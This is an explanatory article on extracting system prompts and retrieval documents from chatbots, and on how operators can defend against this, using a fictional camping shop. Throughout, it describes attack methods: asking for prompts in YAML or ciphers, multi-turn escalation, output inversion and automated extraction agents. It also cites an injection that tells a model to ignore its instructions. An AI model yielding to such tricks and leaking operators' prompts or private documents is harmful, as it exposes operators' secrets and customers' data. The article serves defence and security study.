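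### Asking for the text

The simplest method is to ask the chatbot to repeat or summarise what it has been told. This can work because language models are good at repeating and summarising text from their context, which includes the system prompt. The prompt is still in the context when the model has been instructed to keep it private.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito were among the first to measure prompt extraction systematically. They wrote five requests by hand, had GPT-4 produce 100 rewordings, and tried them on 11 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. For GPT-4 they used a shorter list of 15. They obtained an approximate match for 68% of prompts on Alpaca-7B, the most resistant model, and for 86% on GPT-4. A full attack on one GPT-4 prompt cost less than a dollar.

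These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Many of the test prompts were short requests that people had typed into ChatGPT, and none in the main experiments were accompanied by an instruction to keep them secret. The hardened prompts in Kaya and colleagues' water-bottle experiment withstood almost all such extraction requests.

### Changing the format or the language

If a plain request fails, a visitor can ask for the system prompt in another form, such as a translation. A translated reply can get past a filter that looks for the prompt's exact words. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito got Bing Chat to disclose its instructions in Japanese and in Finnish, then translated them back into English. The same request in English failed, probably because such a filter blocked the reply.

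Asking for a system prompt in a different format can overcome the model's own refusal to reveal it. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) wrote 80 system prompts containing secrets and kept the 46 that none of their seven models revealed when asked directly. They then asked for each of these prompts in a series of formats and ciphers.

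| Requested form | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| YAML (a layout for configuration files) | 96% | 61% |
| TOML (another such layout) | 91% | 63% |
| JSON (a common data format) | 24% | 37% |
| Base64 (a standard text encoding) | 9% | 4% |
| Morse code | 7% | 9% |

Sahu and colleagues suggest that the model treats the request as a harmless formatting job, so it does not refuse as it learned to do with direct requests. That is consistent with the difference in results between configuration files and ciphers, but it does not explain why JSON, at least as ordinary a format as YAML, worked so much less well on GPT-4.1 mini. Small changes of wording also had large effects. Asking for a comment in TOML format worked better than asking for TOML. The percentages count any disclosure, including a fragment or a paraphrase, which is a much looser criterion than an approximate match.

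### Questions in stages

A patient visitor can begin with what the chatbot helps with, go on to what it declines and which rule wins when two conflict, and only then ask for everything together. Each request goes slightly beyond an answer the model has already given. The earlier answers stay in the context, where they make further disclosure the natural continuation. (A forged history supplies such answers without the model having given them.)

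*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides extraction techniques by the weakness they exploit. Structural techniques use an unusual form of request that safety training did not cover. Persuasive techniques, such as claiming authority or offering something in return, exploit the conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to be discreet. Both kinds can be spread over several turns. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, for example, refused direct requests but described its operating rules after the attacker first asked for help with other things. The attack on GPT-5.2-Codex took 11 turns.

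### Reconstruction from ordinary answers

A visitor may be able to extract a system prompt without asking about the chatbot's instructions. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) asked a chatbot for 16 short answers to each of four innocent questions: what it is like, what one can ask it, when it is useful and how it compares with ChatGPT. A second, much smaller model, output2prompt, then used the 64 answers to generate the prompt most likely to have produced them.

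The training data for output2prompt consisted of 25,000 synthetic system prompts and the answers GPT-3.5 gave under each. The method works because a system prompt influences many different answers, which together reveal much of its content. A filter for suspicious requests doesn't stop the attack because none of its requests look suspicious.

On new synthetic prompts, the reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 98.1 (out of 100) to the originals, but a BLEU score of only 36.8. On 29 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish customised versions of ChatGPT, the figures were 89.9 and 6.4. GPT-4o judged that 99% of the reconstructions of synthetic prompts would produce outputs similar to the original's, but only 66% of those of real prompts. Part of the gap probably comes from style, because GPT-3.5 had written all the synthetic prompts in the same way. The method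 transferred well to other models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, without retraining.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov regard exact wording as "overkill" for someone who wants to clone an application. Of the grades above, output2prompt is designed to produce a substitute, and it usually recovers much of the meaning in the process. It can't recover a rule that hasn't affected the answers. The researchers give the example of a prompt that turns a historian into a technology forecaster when the user types a certain keyword. A visitor who doesn't know the keyword sees only the historian. Likewise, a special rule for Northbeck orders above £1,000 would not show in answers about camping stoves.

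### Letting software choose the method

Zheng and colleagues automated the choice among such techniques. Their system, JustAsk, is a coding agent, a language model that can run programs and pursue a task over many steps. It has 28 techniques, or skills, which the researchers designed by hand: 14 for single messages and 14 for longer conversations. The agent writes the actual messages and picks the skills by an upper-confidence-bound rule, a standard way of dividing attempts between options with unknown success rates. Each skill s gets the score

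UCB(s) = r̄ₛ + c √(ln N / nₛ)

where r̄ₛ is the skill's success rate so far, nₛ is the number of times the agent has tried it, N is the number of attempts with all skills, and c is √2. The first term favours skills that have worked, and the second favours skills the agent has hardly tried. Suppose that after 12 attempts one skill has succeeded in three of its six tries, while another has failed in its only try. The first scores 0.50 + 0.91 = 1.41 and the second 0 + 2.23 = 2.23, so the agent gives the second another chance.

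The researchers allowed 20 attempts per model, fewer than the number of skills, so the rule cannot have had much data on any one model. More data was seldom needed, because 33 of the 41 commercial models tested disclosed their system prompts after a single request to reflect on their own guidelines. In a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, the rule helped. The best extraction after five attempts had a similarity of 0.867 to the original, against 0.757 when the agent chose skills at random. After ten attempts the gap was smaller, at 0.889 against 0.867.

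Raccoon, a catalogue of handwritten requests, was a strong competitor to JustAsk. With three attempts at a 1,168-token prompt, it reached a similarity of 0.950 on DeepSeek V3, compared with 0.752 for JustAsk, and it also scored clearly higher on a Gemini Flash model. The two were level on Claude Sonnet 4, and JustAsk was slightly ahead on GPT-4o. Adaptive search seems to help mainly on models that resist the well-known requests.

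JustAsk succeeded on all 41 models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Since most of the real prompts are secret, the researchers defined success as a *consistency score* of at least 0.7. The score is the average of two cosine similarities, one between answers obtained with the same skill and one between answers obtained with different skills. The success rate drops to 73% with a threshold of 0.8 and to 46% with 0.85.

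JustAsk obtained literal prompt text from only one model, Grok 4.1 Fast. It obtained a detailed description with specific rules for 29% of the models. For the remaining 68%, it obtained little more than the model's identity and a general commitment to being helpful, honest and harmless.

### Whether agreement proves an extraction

Checking extracted text by comparing several attempts is an old idea in this field. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito trained a small model on 16,000 extraction attempts for which they knew the true prompt. It estimated how much of the prompt an attempt contained by comparing it with the other attempts on the same target. They reasoned that different requests are unlikely to produce the same made-up text. When the small model's confidence was at least 90%, its estimate was right more than 90% of the time on five of the language models they examined, and about 80% of the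 time on Alpaca-7B.

People who maintain public collections of leaked prompts do something similar by hand. They repeat an extraction in separate sessions and check that the result is plausible for the product, according to *AISPA* (2026), a study of such prompts. A mismatch between two extractions does not prove that either is false, though. Two recorded versions of GPT-5's prompt overlapped by only 26% because the collectors had captured them on different dates and with different tools switched on.

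Agreement is much weaker evidence in the JustAsk study than in the 2023 experiments, where a hidden prompt always existed and the question was whether the attacker had found it. Zheng and colleagues reached their 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through a programming interface. Developers using such an interface normally supply the system prompt themselves, and there may be no other. A model with no system prompt can still describe how it was trained to behave, and will probably do so in much the same way each time. The study's worked example compares two answers that both profess helpfulness, safety and honesty and decline illegal requests. The pair scores 0.891, but almost any commercial assistant could have given either answer.

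Some of the successes look doubtful for this reason. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer. Step3, made by StepFun, named three different developers depending on the skill, and still passed with a score of 0.770. Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles but denied having a verbatim document. GPT-5.2-Codex ended its 11 turns with a template that it presented as fictional. The researchers acknowledge that their score measures agreement, not accuracy, where no public original exists.

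They also ran checks against known prompts, which came out better:

| Target | Source of the true prompt | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (one of its sub-agents) | The program's unpacked code | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Published by its developer, xAI | 0.89 |
| Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool | Open source code | 0.872 |
| Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool | Open source code | 0.671 |

In a controlled experiment, consistency scores also had a correlation of 0.94 with similarity to the true prompt. So where a system prompt exists, JustAsk often recovers its meaning, and consistency is a fair guide to how well it did. But all these targets had a prompt to find, so the checks don't show what score a model without one would get. The 100% therefore can't be read as the share of models that leaked a hidden prompt.

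A control group would help to settle this. Chen and colleagues built one to help prompt owners find out whether another chatbot is running a stolen copy of their prompt. They ask both chatbots the same questions and measure how similar the answers are. They then subtract the similarity between the answers from the owner's chatbot and those produced under an unrelated prompt from the same field. Only the remainder counts as evidence of copying. The equivalent for JustAsk would be to compare each model's self-description with those of the other 40. If descriptions from different models are as similar as two from the same model, the agreement is evidence only that AI assistants describe themselves alike.

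In the same study, Chen and colleagues wrote paraphrased copies of eight prompts and ran them on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus, which gives some idea of how well a substitute can work. A copy outscored an unrelated prompt in about 88% of comparisons when it ran on the same model as the original and in 73% when it ran on a different one, compared with 50% expected by chance. A competitor therefore gains from knowing which model a chatbot uses. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito identified the model correctly for 72% of 60 test chatbots by running their extracted prompts on six candidate models and picking the one whose answers most resembled the chatbot's.

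The prompt's effect also depends on the question. The prompt explained 43% of the variation in answers to school mathematics problems, but under 2% for a broad test of factual knowledge. If two shops' chatbots have the same returns policy in their indexes, they will probably answer a question about the returns deadline alike under almost any prompt. Northbeck would do better to ask about a disputed refund if it wanted to find out whether a rival had copied its prompt.

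### Longer prompts and filtered replies

Most early experiments used short prompts and let the attacker read everything the model wrote. Li and colleagues tested extraction in more realistic conditions, with 150 prompts at five levels of complexity.

| Level | Typical length in tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | A role for the model to play |
| 2 | 250 | A role, with an output format or tools |
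| 3 | 500 | Role, format, tools and step-by-step logic |
| 4 | 600 | The same, with defences against extraction |
| 5 | Over 4,000 | Real prompts from commercial products |

An existing attack based on direct requests grew weaker from level to level on every similarity measure. Length alone cannot explain this decline, because the higher levels also add structure and defences. In the 2023 experiments, which used mostly short prompts, length made almost no difference. The attack also weakened when the software returned only the final answer, without the model's reasoning and tool records, as many products now do.

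Li and colleagues then built a stronger attack, ExtraHerO. It starts from a blank outline of a typical system prompt, with sections for the role, workflow, tools, output format and constraints. One model questions the chatbot. A second compares the replies with the outline and describes what is still missing, and the first model asks about that next. The attack stops when replies contain almost no new words. If new words keep appearing but the description of what is missing stays the same, the software treats this as a sign that the chatbot is making things up, and restarts with a different approach to questioning.

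The researchers judged the results in three ways. *Fidelity* is how similar the extracted prompt is to the original. *Functionality* is how similar the answers to the same questions are under the two prompts. *Adversarial utility* is how much using the extracted prompt raises the success rate of a later attack, in this case a prompt injection designed to make GPT-4o print a set phrase.

| Extraction method | Fidelity: sentence similarity | Fidelity: keywords found | Success of the later injection |
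|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 13% |
| Direct request | 50 | 17% | 54% |
| output2prompt | 41 | 0.3% | 41% |
| Asking for the text after a likely opening phrase | 61 | 20% | 67% |
| ExtraHerO | 75 | 31% | 77% |

Even ExtraHerO found less than a third of the keywords on average, and its results varied widely between prompts. Its improvement over earlier methods was smallest on functionality, averaging 2.3%, compared with 12.5% on fidelity. The small gain may be due to the ten test questions, which asked in general terms about the chatbot's role and how it would approach a task. Such questions would be unlikely to reveal whether a copy of Northbeck's chatbot had the store credit rule.

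The adversarial utility of ExtraHerO is 63 percentage points, but the experiment changed the wording of the attacker's request as well as adding the extracted prompt. Without an extracted prompt, the attacker bluntly told the model to ignore its instructions, whereas the request sent with an extracted prompt was less confrontational. The output2prompt reconstructions contained almost none of the original's keywords, yet the injection succeeded three times as often with them as with no extracted text. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the better-worded request. Attaching an unrelated prompt to that request would have separated the two effects.

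## Whether a leaked system prompt matters, and how to protect one

A patient visitor can probably learn much of what Northbeck's system prompt contains, but people disagree about how much that matters. Researchers who study extraction usually treat the prompt as valuable property. OWASP's 2025 risk list entry *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* says that disclosure is not the real risk.

### OWASP's argument

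The argument has four steps:

1. Visitors can get at a system prompt. Training a model not to reveal it helps, but guarantees nothing.
2. A visitor who never sees the wording can still work out many of the rules by using the chatbot and observing what it does.
3. The prompt should therefore contain nothing secret, such as a password, and no permission should depend on it.
4. Once the operator has seen to this, disclosure does little harm. If a leak does cause damage, the underlying fault is that someone stored a secret in the wrong place or left a security check to the model.

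OWASP's 2026 list keeps the argument but applies it to more than system prompts. Invicti explains that the entry on hidden context exposure also covers tool definitions and retrieved policy text, and treats a leak as something that makes other attacks worse. A leak's severity can range from informational to critical. SecureFlag, a security training company, says exposure starts to matter when the text materially increases what an attacker can do.

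It makes sense for operators to assume that visitors can extract a system prompt, because they have to decide where to keep a password before knowing how good future attacks will be. The assumption may not hold for a particular chatbot, since many reported extractions recovered only general descriptions, and some defences cut near-verbatim copying almost to zero.

Attackers can learn less about a system prompt by studying the chatbot's answers than by extracting the text. They can infer rules that affect many answers, such as those on tone and scope, so hiding these is mostly futile. A rule that applies only to orders above £1,000 is harder to infer, and a password in the prompt may not affect the answers at all. The advice about secrets therefore depends only on the risk of extraction.

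There are two different reasons behind the advice to keep secrets and permissions out of the prompt. Anyone who reads the prompt learns its secrets, whereas a permission fails when the model disregards the prompt, which can happen even if nobody has read it. One of OWASP's examples blurs this distinction. A bank's system prompt gives a daily transaction limit of $5,000, and OWASP warns that attackers who learn the figure can exceed it. But knowing the limit doesn't help attackers if the bank's server rejects transactions that exceed it, and if only the chatbot enforces the limit, even a customer who doesn't know about it could exceed it.

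OWASP concludes that disclosing a system prompt does little harm in itself, but this holds only if the operator can move everything that matters out of the prompt. Sometimes the operator can't, because the text itself is valuable or would cause harm if disclosed.

### What an operator can't move out

Some businesses depend on their prompts for income. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, point to marketplaces where people trade prompts, and argue that for many products the system prompt is what distinguishes a specialised application from the general model underneath. The owner of such a product can't move the valuable part into code, because the model has to read it. This is a good objection for a firm that sells, say, a tutoring assistant whose whole design is a long prompt, but a weak one for most website chatbots. Nearly a third of the prompts that Kaya and colleagues recovered from live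 sites were exact copies of known templates, and a rival who copied Northbeck's prompt would still lack its stock, prices and customers.

A leaked prompt can also help an attacker plan later attacks. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an attacker who learns that a model answers in more detail in an educational context, then claims to be in one. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a prompt extracted with ExtraHerO raised the success rate of a later injection by 63 percentage points, though part of that gain may have come from the better-worded request.

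Their results for other extraction methods help to roughly separate the effect of an accurate copy from that of the better-worded request, because all of these methods used the same request. The output2prompt reconstructions were very poor copies, so they can serve as a makeshift control. They raised the success rate by about 27 points, probably because of the better request and the presence of any plausible prompt. ExtraHerO's result is another 36 points higher, which is better evidence that an accurate copy helps. However, accuracy and success are only loosely related, since T-GPS, which gradually refines a draft prompt, reached 71% with only 10% of the keywords. Li and colleagues suggest that the attack depends on a few critical constraints and can succeed despite mistakes in the rest.

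The injection in this experiment only made the chatbot print a set phrase. A leaked prompt is more useful to an attacker when the system can take actions. Li and colleagues also extracted prompts from six agents that operate phones, browsers or computers, and used what they learned about one web agent's tools to redirect it to a page of their choosing. An operator whose chatbot has tools therefore has more reason to worry about a leak, and even more reason to restrict the tools in code.

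A leaked prompt can also embarrass the company, a harm that OWASP's entry does not cover. If Northbeck's prompt tells the chatbot to offer store credit before mentioning a refund, a customer could make the company look bad by publishing that instruction, even though no security control has failed. Customers can also notice the practice without seeing the prompt, so Northbeck should drop it unless it is willing to defend it in public.

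### Three prompts for Northbeck

For each line of a system prompt, Northbeck can ask what would happen if a stranger read it or if the model ignored it.

If the prompt only tells the chatbot to be friendly and brief, and to discuss nothing but camping equipment, orders and returns, a leak does very little harm, since a visitor could learn as much from the greeting and a couple of refusals. A rival might save an hour's writing, and someone who wants free homework help learns a little about how to phrase the request. If the model ignores the topic rule, Northbeck pays for the off-topic answers, so it makes sense to cap the length of conversations and the monthly bill in code. The other instructions can stay in the prompt.

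A leak could cost Northbeck money if the prompt also allowed a discount of up to 15% for customers who hesitate over the price. Suppose that 500 customers a month bargain over orders averaging £120, and that they currently get 6% off. If the 15% figure appeared on a bargain hunters' forum and all of them held out for it, Northbeck would give away another 9% of £60,000, or £5,400 a month. It could also lose money without a leak, if a visitor persuaded the model to offer 40% off.

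To prevent excessive discounts, the function that issues discount codes should reject any discount above the limit. To keep the limit private, the server should calculate each customer's offer in its own code and give the model only that offer. A visitor who extracts the prompt then finds an offer the chatbot was about to make anyway. Customers can still estimate the limit by comparing their offers.

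The worst case is a prompt that contains the password to the stock database so that the chatbot can check availability. Anyone who extracts the prompt and can reach the database over the network may be able to read or alter the records. The model doesn't need the password, because the server can keep it, query the database when the model outputs a request for a stock level, and return only the number. The database account should be able to read stock figures and nothing else. If the password has ever been in a prompt, Northbeck should change it.

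Telling the model that a password is confidential does not reliably protect it. One of Sahu and colleagues' test prompts contained a secret key and an order never to reveal, repeat or mention it. Models refused direct requests for such secrets, but several disclosed them when asked to print the prompt as a configuration file.

### Companies that publish their prompts

Some large AI companies no longer keep the system prompts of certain products secret. Anthropic's *Release Notes* have included the default system prompts of Claude's web and mobile apps since August 2024, starting with those for three models. Anthropic promised to log later changes, according to the announcement quoted by Dataconomy (2024), which adds that these prompts do not affect customers who use Claude through the API. Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, said that the disclosures would be regular but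 did not explain why the company was making them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior*. Dataconomy interprets publication as a way to build trust by letting outsiders understand how Claude produces its answers. Willison (2024), in *26th August 2024*, a blog entry on the release, finds the prompts interesting because they work a little like documentation that the companies never published elsewhere.

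xAI has published Grok's system prompt on GitHub. Zheng and colleagues found that Grok also described its instructions in detail without resistance, and they regard this as a deliberate design choice.

Both companies' main asset is the model, and publishing a prompt doesn't give the model away. Northbeck rents a model that its competitors can rent too, so its prompt is a larger part of what sets its chatbot apart. Still, if the prompt covers only tone and scope, Northbeck would lose little by publishing it. Curious visitors would then have nothing to extract, and employees who know that customers will read the prompt are less likely to put a password in it.

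### Telling the model to keep quiet

The simplest protection is a sentence in the system prompt that tells the model not to reveal the prompt. This relies on the instruction hierarchy, under which the operator's rule should take priority over a visitor's request. Zheng and colleagues tested such a sentence on four models with known prompts, along with an "attack-aware" version that describes the known extraction techniques and how to recognise and respond to them. The table shows how similar the extracted text was to the original, so lower scores mean better protection.

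| Model | No defence | "Do not reveal" | Attack-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

On average, the simple sentence reduced similarity by 6.0% and the attack-aware text by 18.4%. These percentages may make the defences look weaker than they are, because cosine similarity between two texts on the same subject is usually well above zero. If an unrelated prompt from the same trade scored 0.5, for example, the attack-aware text would have removed about 60% of the attacker's gain above that level, and the simple sentence about 20%. Zheng and colleagues did not report such a baseline.

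A simple safety instruction looks much more effective under a different measure. In *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Das, Amini and Wu (2025) counted only near-verbatim copies, with a similarity of at least 0.9. Without a defence, their attacks succeeded on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 in 29–99% of cases, depending on the attack and the set of prompts. Adding the instruction reduced the rate to 0% in every test of these two models, but left it at 65–75% for Gemma-2, a small open model. However, the rates reported with the defence are identical for all three types of attack in every row, which would be surprising if the researchers had measured each type separately.

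The two studies are compatible if an instruction mainly stops a model from repeating its prompt and has less effect on how it describes itself. Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they told GPT-4o to ignore requests for its instructions, the share of keywords that ExtraHerO found fell from 50% to 15%, but sentence similarity fell only from 81 to 73. The instruction had no effect on output2prompt, which works without requesting the prompt. None of these attacks had been adapted to the defence.

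The main drawback of a warning is the extra text, which the software sends again at every turn. A 500-token warning would add 10,000 tokens to a 20-turn conversation, or 11% in the earlier example. It might also make the chatbot evasive when a customer innocently asks what it can do. Zheng and colleagues measured only the quality of extraction, so their experiment can't show how often that happens.

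### Searching for better wording

Jawad and Brunel automate the search for protective wording. Their method, Prompt Sensitivity Minimization (PSM), adds a short text called a shield to the end of the system prompt, because models often follow the most recent of two conflicting instructions. The search works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, proposes five shields.
2. The software tests each shield against 50 extraction requests and a set of ordinary questions.
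3. It shows the model the best ten shields so far, with their scores, and asks for five better ones.
4. It repeats this for up to ten rounds, or stops once a shield is good enough.

Each shield S gets a score, which the search tries to make as low as possible:

score(S) = L(S) + 100 · max(0, 0.9 − U(S))

L measures leakage by how much of the prompt's wording appears in order in the replies, and is close to the leakage from the most successful request. U is the usefulness of ordinary answers compared with those given without the shield. The second term is zero while answers keep at least 90% of their usefulness, and becomes a heavy penalty below that. Without this term, the best shield might be an order to refuse everything.

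Jawad and Brunel then tried requests they had not used in the search. The table gives results for 30 application-style prompts and the 59 requests in the Raccoon catalogue. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged that the reply contained at least a paraphrase of the prompt.

| Defence | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 59% | 27% |
| Decoy prompt | 39% | 41% | 32% |
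| "Do not reveal" | 28% | 51% | 11% |
| Filter for five-word overlaps | 18% | 3% | 5% |
| PSM | 8% | 5% | 4% |

The decoy, a false instruction to be a superhero who saves the world, actually made matters worse on GPT-4o mini.

PSM is the most consistent of these defences, but the rates are averages over all the requests, and an attacker can try the whole list. If 5% of attempts succeeded independently, 59 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. The real chance would be much lower if the same few system prompts leak repeatedly, but the averages don't show whether this happens. The experiment also didn't test multi-turn conversations, and the researchers warn that a shield may not protect against kinds of attack that were missing from the search.

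The secrecy notice seems to have done little harm to ordinary answers. Their usefulness, measured by similarity to reference answers from GPT-4o, was between 99.7% and 114.8% of its original level. A secrecy notice is unlikely to make answers 15% more useful, so small differences in this measure probably mean little. The search takes a lot of computation, but the operator does it in advance and afterwards only has to run a slightly longer prompt.

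### Hardening against encoded requests

The "do not reveal" sentence often fails when a visitor asks for the prompt in another format. Sahu and colleagues tried to fix this by having a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, rewrite each system prompt once, before use. Without listing particular encodings, the rewritten version forbids disclosing any part of the secret or anything that would help to reconstruct it. It tells the chatbot to refuse any request that would expose the secret, and gives this rule priority over whatever the user asks.

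The share of prompts that leaked changed as follows:

| Requested form | GPT-4.1 mini, before → after | Gemini 2.5 Flash, before → after | Llama 3 8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAML | 96% → 63% | 61% → 4% | 89% → 54% |
| TOML | 91% → 41% | 63% → 7% | 87% → 61% |
| JSON | 24% → 4% | 37% → 7% | 67% → 57% |
| Base64 | 9% → 0% | 4% → 2% | 9% → 4% |

The benefit depends heavily on the model. An operator using Gemini 2.5 Flash might be satisfied with these results, but GPT-4.1 mini still disclosed something from most of the prompts when asked for YAML. The same model also rewrote the prompts and judged whether the replies leaked, although people checked a sample of its judgements. Rewriting makes the prompt longer but adds no step when the chatbot answers. Sahu and colleagues did not measure its effect on ordinary answers, and a rule against transforming protected text could plausibly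 make a chatbot refuse to translate its own returns policy.

### Replacing the prompt

Another approach is to replace the prompt with a substitute that has the same effect on the model but is useless to a reader. A model converts each token of text into a list of numbers before processing it. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes "soft" prompts, which the operator creates by adjusting these numbers directly until the model behaves as it would under the original prompt. The resulting numbers need not correspond to any words. According to Jawad and Brunel, ProxyPrompt, the best-known example, is designed to answer ordinary questions as usual while making anything an attacker extracts meaningless.

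They also point out that these methods often require access to the model's internals, which is the main obstacle. Northbeck rents its model and can send it only text, so it would have to run an open model of its own to use them. A substitute is also meant to preserve the chatbot's behaviour, so a rival who collects enough ordinary answers could still build a working copy.

### Checking the reply for overlaps

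An output filter doesn't rely on the model to protect the system prompt. The server compares each reply with the prompt and blocks it if the two share, for example, five consecutive words. This works well against literal copying. In Jawad and Brunel's experiment, the filter cut the attack success rate on GPT-4.1 mini from 59% to 3%.

They then repeated the requests but asked for the reply in another language, such as French or Portuguese. The filter reduced the success rate only from 59% to 48%, and on GPT-5 mini from 35% to 32%. PSM kept the rates at 6% and 9%. A translation shares almost no five-word sequences with the original, and a paraphrase can avoid them too. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues had already judged such filters insufficient in 2023. The filter tested by Das and colleagues looks more reliable, with rates of 0–2% on the GPT models, but they counted only near-verbatim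 copies, which the filter removes.

An operator could compare meanings instead of words, but this would block some answers that customers need. *PromptKeeper* (2024), a study of another output defence, points out that ordinary questions such as "How can you help me?" also draw out the prompt's content, because the prompt describes the chatbot's role. At Northbeck, a good answer to that question paraphrases the prompt's rules on scope. Even with the word filter, a customer who asks about returns may receive an error message if the prompt contains "You can return unused goods within 30 days". Northbeck can avoid this by keeping its policies in the index and checking replies only against the parts of the prompt it wants to hide.

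A filter that examines one message at a time can also miss an extraction spread over several innocent-looking questions. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) addresses this with AdvGuard, which first checks each message for an open extraction attempt and then looks for related questions across the conversation. AdvGuard doesn't need access to the system prompt or the replies. But on a public site without accounts, a visitor can spread the questions over several sessions, and the operator may be unable to connect them.

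### When secrecy is worth paying for

Let H be the harm a leak would do, and let p₀ and p₁ be the chances of a leak without and with a protection that costs C. The protection is worth buying if

(p₀ − p₁) · H > C

Operators should reduce H first, because they can often bring it close to zero by moving a password or a permission out of the prompt and into code. This also protects against attacks nobody has thought of yet, whereas the measured reductions in p apply to particular models and requests.

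C is mostly the cost of false refusals. Suppose Northbeck's chatbot gives 50,000 replies a month and protective text adds 300 tokens to each. At an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens, the extra text costs $15 a month. If it also causes one false refusal in every thousand replies, 50 customers a month don't get an answer, which will probably cost Northbeck more than the tokens.

For a prompt about tone and scope, H is so small that Northbeck should add at most a single "do not reveal" sentence. Secrecy matters more to a company whose product is mostly its prompt, since it can't move the wording elsewhere. Such a company could combine an optimised shield with an overlap filter, provided it tests both on real customers' questions. The combination would make literal copying much harder, but a competitor could still imitate the product by studying its answers.

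## Copying the documents behind the chatbot

A competitor who has copied Northbeck's system prompt still lacks the documents that the chatbot answers from. *Document extraction* means recovering the contents of the index through repeated questions. The harm depends mainly on whether the index holds anything that isn't already public.

### What is in the index but not on the website

Most of the index consists of Northbeck's own web pages, which are quicker to download directly, and more accurate, than to extract from the chatbot a few chunks at a time. Copying them through the chatbot makes Northbeck pay for the replies but discloses nothing new. Copying the supplier's price list would disclose information, because a stranger can reach it only through the chatbot.

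Website owners can also add unpublished text to an index on purpose. Past support conversations are tempting because they contain real questions with answers that worked, but they also contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. Kaya and colleagues came across live chatbots that revealed email addresses and past customer service conversations. They give no count, so it is unclear how common this is. The plugins they studied had no built-in tools for filtering out personal data, so website owners, who are mostly not experts, had to do it themselves.

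This kind of leak can happen without an attacker. In an example from *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025), someone asks an AI medical assistant about the common side effects of radiation therapy. The search retrieves a confidential record, and the reply includes details that identify a patient.

Some collections are worth protecting as a whole even though visitors may read any part of them. *Connect the Dots* (2026) gives the example of a company's troubleshooting records, where each answer helps a customer with one fault. A copy of the full set could help a rival offer the same support.

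### Where answering ends and copying begins

The system prompt is in the model's context for every reply, so one well-written request may be enough to extract all of it. A document chunk enters the context only when a question retrieves it, so an attacker who wants the whole index has to retrieve every chunk and also get the model to disclose it.

Document extraction is harder to tell apart from ordinary use, because the chatbot is meant to share what its documents contain. A customer comparing twenty tents and a rival copying the catalogue might send the same messages. But the customer asks about what they need to know, while the rival asks about whatever hasn't come up yet and ends up with a collection that can replace the original. In *Silent Leaks*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) extracted knowledge using only harmless-looking questions. They built a substitute chatbot from the answers,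 and it performed almost as well as the original on several tasks.

Not every attacker wants the whole index. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates three aims:

| Aim | What the attacker wants | At Northbeck |
|---|---|---|
| Membership test | To know whether a particular document is in the index | Checking whether a named customer has complained |
| Targeted extraction | Selected records | The supplier's price for one tent |
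| Aggregate extraction | As much as possible of a collection whose contents are unknown | The whole index |

Nearly all the measurements below concern aggregate extraction, which takes hundreds of questions. The chatbot could reveal the supplier's price for one tent in reply to a single question, so a low score for aggregate extraction doesn't mean that private records are safe.

### The two parts of an extraction query

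A typical extraction query combines text on some subject with a command telling the model to reproduce whatever the search returns. The text steers the search towards particular chunks. The attacker changes the text in every query and usually keeps the command the same.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, measured the two parts separately. They ran six published attacks, with 200 queries each, on chatbots built from four document collections. If each query retrieves k chunks, N queries can bring back at most kN different ones. Let R be the share of this maximum that the attack retrieves, and S the share of queries for which the model reproduces at least one retrieved chunk, with more than half of its wording. The share of the maximum that leaks is then roughly

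L ≈ R × S

The table shows how well this works for one attack on a collection of company emails. The attack, from *Pirates of the RAG* (2024), uses a language model to write queries that explore new keywords.

| Model | Retrieved (R) | Reproduced (S) | R × S | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.4% | 100% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 99.0% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 81.2% | 58.5% | 47.5% | 46.2% |
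| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 6.8% |

These are shares of kN, so they don't measure how much of the index was copied. With k = 3, a leakage of 88% would be about 530 chunks, which might be a small shop's whole index or a tiny part of a large archive.

The search finds similar amounts of new material whichever model writes the replies, so the differences come almost entirely from the command. DeepSeek-V3 is still vulnerable to another attack, RAG-Thief, which got it to reproduce chunks for 97% of queries and leaked 64% of the maximum. The same attack leaked only 3% from GPT-5.1. An operator who tests a chatbot against one attack therefore learns little about how it would withstand others.

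Models that scored higher on a standard instruction-following test tended to reproduce more of the passages (a correlation of 0.58). This makes sense because a command to repeat the passages is itself an instruction. Northbeck might well increase the risk of copying by switching to a more capable model.

### Covering an index of unknown size

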